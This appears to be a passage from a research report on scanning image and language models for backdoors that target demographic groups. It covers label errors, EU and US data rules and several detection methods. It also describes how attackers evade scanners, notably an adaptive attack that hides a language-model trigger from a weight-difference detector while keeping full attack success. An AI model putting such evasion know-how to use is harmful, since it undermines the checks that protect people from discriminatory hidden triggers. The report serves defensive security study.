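Leaving some members out of a group harms the search for a trigger less than including outsiders does. Suppose a classifier mislabels 34.7% of women as men but labels every man correctly, and the sample has equal numbers of men and women. The group labelled female is too small but contains only women, so a search for a trigger that targets women still works. The group labelled male is about 26% female, so a trigger that targeted men, with the same success rates as the FairFace trigger, would flip only about 78% of that group.

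A method that compares groups has to allow for errors in both. If r is the share of inputs labelled as "everyone else" that truly belong there, the gap between the trigger's success rates on the two labelled groups is:

(q + r − 1)·(a − b)

With q and r both at 0.9, the FairFace trigger's gap falls from 75 to 60 percentage points, which is still large. If the labels are no better than chance, q + r equals 1 and the gap disappears. Comparing groups is therefore more robust to moderate labelling errors than requiring a 99% success rate.

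### Combined attributes and missing groups

An attacker can target a combination of attributes, such as Black women. FairFace in its full labeling has seven races, two sexes and nine age groups, which make 126 combinations. Its 108,501 images average about 861 per combination, but a scanner with 1,000 images would average only about eight per combination.

The table shows how a trigger aimed at Black women would perform if it had the FairFace trigger's success rates and the sample had equal numbers of each race and sex.

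| How the scanner splits the inputs | Number of groups | Largest share of Black women in any group | Share of that group that the trigger flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 7.1% | 27.4% |
| By sex | 2 | 14.3% | 32.8% |
| By race | 7 | 50% | 59.6% |
| By race and sex | 14 | 100% | 97.1% |

Searching by sex and then separately by race would miss this trigger. Searching each combination of sex and race could find it, and would also cover triggers that target broader groups, because a trigger that works on women in general should also work on Black women. The scanner therefore doesn't need separate searches for the broader groups, as long as the smaller groups have enough images.

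In Zheng and colleagues' task, the model predicts age, so only race and sex can define the groups. Combining them gives 14 groups, which with five target classes requires 70 searches, compared with 10 for sex alone. If pattern sizes follow a normal curve and the searches are independent, the chance of at least one false outlier in a clean model rises from about 21% with 10 searches to about 80% with 70. The scan would also require 1,400 labelled photographs, at 20 per group in each age band.

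Scanning more combinations of attributes doesn't help if the list omits the attribute the attacker targeted. The attacker might choose people who wear glasses, or patients from one hospital. If such people made up a tenth of every group on the scanner's list, a trigger with FairFace's success rates would flip about 30% of each group, the same as in an unsplit sample. A report of a clean result should therefore list the attributes and groups scanned.

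### European rules on sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts the processing of some data that a backdoor scan might use. As Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) explain in *The Digital Omnibus*, it generally bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban, which has ten exceptions, also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify people, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

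Sex and age are not among the GDPR's special categories of data, so a label marking a face as female-looking is not special-category data in itself, although the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply to photographs of identifiable people. Race labels are special-category data, and so are skin-lesion images linked to a patient, because they concern health. Labeling a comment as discussing a Jewish topic does not necessarily reveal the author's religion, so the BadFair scan may raise fewer problems than a scan that sorts people by their own religion.

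Explicit consent is one of the exceptions. Because a search can work with a few dozen images per group, someone scanning a face classifier could recruit volunteers who agree to have their race recorded for this purpose. It would be much harder to find enough consenting patients under 20 with each of several skin conditions.

Another exception, Article 9(2)(g), allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it. The EU's AI Act contains such a provision for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or put them on the market. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI widened it. According to Recital 9 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), harmful bias can also come from deployers, the organisations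 that use a system, and from systems outside the high-risk category.

The permission now stands in Article 4a. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Other providers and all deployers may do so if the possible biases are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Both permissions have the same conditions:

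- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively
- technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and security measures include pseudonymisation
- only authorised people have access, with documented controls and a duty of confidentiality
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
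- its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked

Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that civil society groups feared the wider permission would lead to broader data collection and harm fundamental rights, while legislators agreed that reducing bias was a legitimate public interest comparable to data protection. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities had raised concerns about the provision in January 2026, although they supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply.

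A proposal separate from the law the EU adopted in July would amend the GDPR itself to let organisations use personal data for AI without prior consent. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) still described it as a proposal in November 2026. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed it. Until such a change becomes law, scanning must comply with Article 9 as it stands.

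### Whether a backdoor scan counts as bias detection

Article 4a doesn't mention backdoors or security scans. The best argument that it covers them is that a group-specific backdoor makes a model discriminate. A model that falsely diagnoses cancer in dark-skinned patients when a trigger is present threatens both health and equal treatment. The article's wording for deployers and other providers is "possible biases", which could include a bias that nobody has yet seen on clean data.

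However, the Act deals with cybersecurity separately, in Article 15. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, Article 42 refers to "the cybersecurity requirements set out in Article 15". Those requirements include measures against data poisoning, but the permission to process sensitive data is tied to bias and, for high-risk providers, more narrowly to the dataset checks that Article 10 requires. An organisation looking for backdoors of every kind would therefore have a weak case for using race labels under Article 4a.

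A scan designed to find discriminatory triggers has a better legal case, but it must still be strictly necessary. An organisation would have to explain why it could not use synthetic faces, for example. It might also struggle to justify collecting sensitive data for a method that performs little better than guessing, as Zheng and colleagues' group-wise search did.

The conditions also affect how an organisation could run the scan. A buyer who uses the model is a deployer, so the 2026 change helps. But an outside auditor may be neither a provider nor a deployer, and the ban on access by other parties could stop the buyer from sending its labelled photographs to the auditor. The auditor might instead supply a search program for the buyer to run. The deletion rule makes it difficult to keep a labelled test set for later versions of the model, so the buyer might have to collect the labels again.

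### American credit rules

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long barred lenders from asking most applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. For many home loans, however, it requires lenders to request information such as race and sex so that regulators can monitor discrimination. A lender may therefore have group labels for scanning a mortgage model that it would lack for a credit card model.

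Regulation B also lets lenders ask applicants about characteristics such as race as part of a self-test, which must be designed and used specifically to check compliance with the fair-lending rules. As in Europe, a search for triggers that make a model discriminate fits this purpose better than a general security scan. Lenders can also estimate race from surnames and addresses, but errors in these estimates would affect the search like any other label errors.

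### Using clusters in place of groups

If group labels are unavailable, a scanner can try to divide the inputs using the model's own internal features. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach for a related problem. It scans self-supervised encoders, which learn to turn images into lists of numbers without class labels. Developers add a classifier later, so the scanner may not know the possible target classes.

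SSL-Cleanse runs a small set of unlabelled images through the encoder and clusters the outputs. For each cluster, it searches for a pattern that makes images from the other clusters resemble that cluster's images in the encoder's output. It looks for both a small patch and a faint change to the whole image, and flags the encoder if any recovered pattern is unusually small or faint.

The method first has to choose the number of clusters. It uses the silhouette score, which for one image is:

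s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

Here, a is the image's average distance from the other images in its cluster, and b is its average distance from the images in the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means the image fits its cluster well, and a negative score means it is closer on average to another cluster. An existing method that uses these scores to choose the number of clusters found only 20 in ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. SSL-Cleanse averages the scores for neighbouring cluster counts, which gave a more stable and accurate estimate.

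In tests on 1,200 encoders, it achieved an average detection rate of 82.2% on ImageNet-100. But it uses clusters in place of target classes, whereas finding a group-specific trigger requires dividing the source images. The attacks it was designed to detect, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, do not target a demographic group, so these results do not show whether clustering could replace group labels.

A scanner could adapt the idea by clustering the clean inputs within each class and searching each cluster separately. This might work because a model with a group-specific backdoor must be able to recognise the target group. However, pose, lighting or background may dominate the model's internal features, and clusters based on those features would still mix the sexes. If one cluster were 80% female, the FairFace trigger would flip about 82% of it, so the cluster would help only if the search accepted a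 success rate that low. The difficulty of finding all 100 ImageNet classes suggests that subtler differences between people could be even harder to separate.

A defender could also lower the success rate required in a class-wide search and look at which inputs the recovered pattern flips. About 82% of the faces that the FairFace trigger flips in an even mix are female, and a person looking through them might notice this without labels. But the search would still have to find the trigger among the extra natural patterns that meet the lower requirement.

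### Separating mixed populations within a class

*Demon in the Variant* (2019) describes SCAn, a method that looks for two populations among the inputs assigned to one class. It partly targets source-specific backdoors, whose triggers work only on chosen source classes. The paper concludes that Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two other defences do not protect well enough against these backdoors.

SCAn treats the internal representation of each image as an average for its class plus some variation, and assumes the variation is similar across classes. For each class, it compares fitting one average to all the images with fitting separate averages to two groups. Suppose one internal feature takes the values 1, 2, 1, 2, 9, 10, 9 and 10. A single average of 5.5 leaves a total squared error of 130, while separate averages of 1.5 and 9.5 leave an error of 2. Two averages always fit at least as well as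 one, so SCAn looks for a class where the improvement is unusually large.

SCAn could suit a group-specific backdoor. In the FairFace model, the 0–9 age band would contain real children and, when the trigger was in use, misclassified women. SCAn would not need sex labels to detect this extra population. The natural difference between the sexes should cause fewer false alarms, because it appears in every age band and would count as ordinary variation.

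SCAn needs triggered images in the data, because clean photographs alone contain no second population to find. It is therefore better suited to checking a training set or monitoring inputs after deployment. The published evidence concerns backdoors tied to a source class, and *Demon in the Variant* reports better protection against one such attack, TaCT. This evidence does not establish how well SCAn works when the source is one demographic group spread across many classes.

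BAN needs neither triggered inputs nor group labels. It succeeded against SSDT, so it is a sensible method to try on group-specific backdoors, but Xu and colleagues did not test it on any.

### Reading a trigger from weight changes

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids the mixed-sample problem with a scanner that uses no test inputs and never runs the suspect model. The method is for language models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further, from an existing base model. The scanner needs the suspect model's parameters, the trusted base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The clean models need not perform the same task.

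The method compares the suspect with one of the clean models. For each weight matrix it examines, ΔW is the difference between the two models' weights. If x is the base model's internal representation of a token at that matrix, the length of the vector ΔW·x shows how strongly the weight difference affects that token. The method averages this length over related matrices to get a score, σ.

The raw scores say little about backdoors, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean models. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ and standard deviation s across pairs of clean models:

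z = (σ − μ) ÷ s

If a token scores 6 where clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 8. The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers and returns the top token made up of at least three letters. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure before running the main tests. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models covered only six trigger phrases, since Khilar trained several models for each phrase. In a separate test of whether the method could detect that a model had a backdoor, the original version flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight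 changes removed both false alarms without causing the method to miss any backdoors.

A group-specific word trigger might leave a similar trace, because the model still has to recognise the trigger words whichever group the text concerns. If the model had learnt to combine an identity term with the trigger, that term might also score highly, and the high score could point to the target group. But ordinary training on comments about religion could also change the model's response to that term, so a high score would not prove that the group was a target.

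Khilar did not test any group-specific triggers. The backdoors made models agree with a user's wrong answer to questions about capital cities, and the largest model had about 500 million parameters. The method works on tokens, so it does not apply directly to the FairFace or skin-lesion models. It also would not help with a text model if the base model were unavailable.

An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the trigger's score low, the method recovered neither of the two triggers at any of four penalty strengths, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each place would have found the trigger, but the scanner would have had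 about ten candidates to check. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause on clean models. For a group-specific trigger, the scanner would also have to test each candidate on texts about the right group, so it would again need at least a few group labels.
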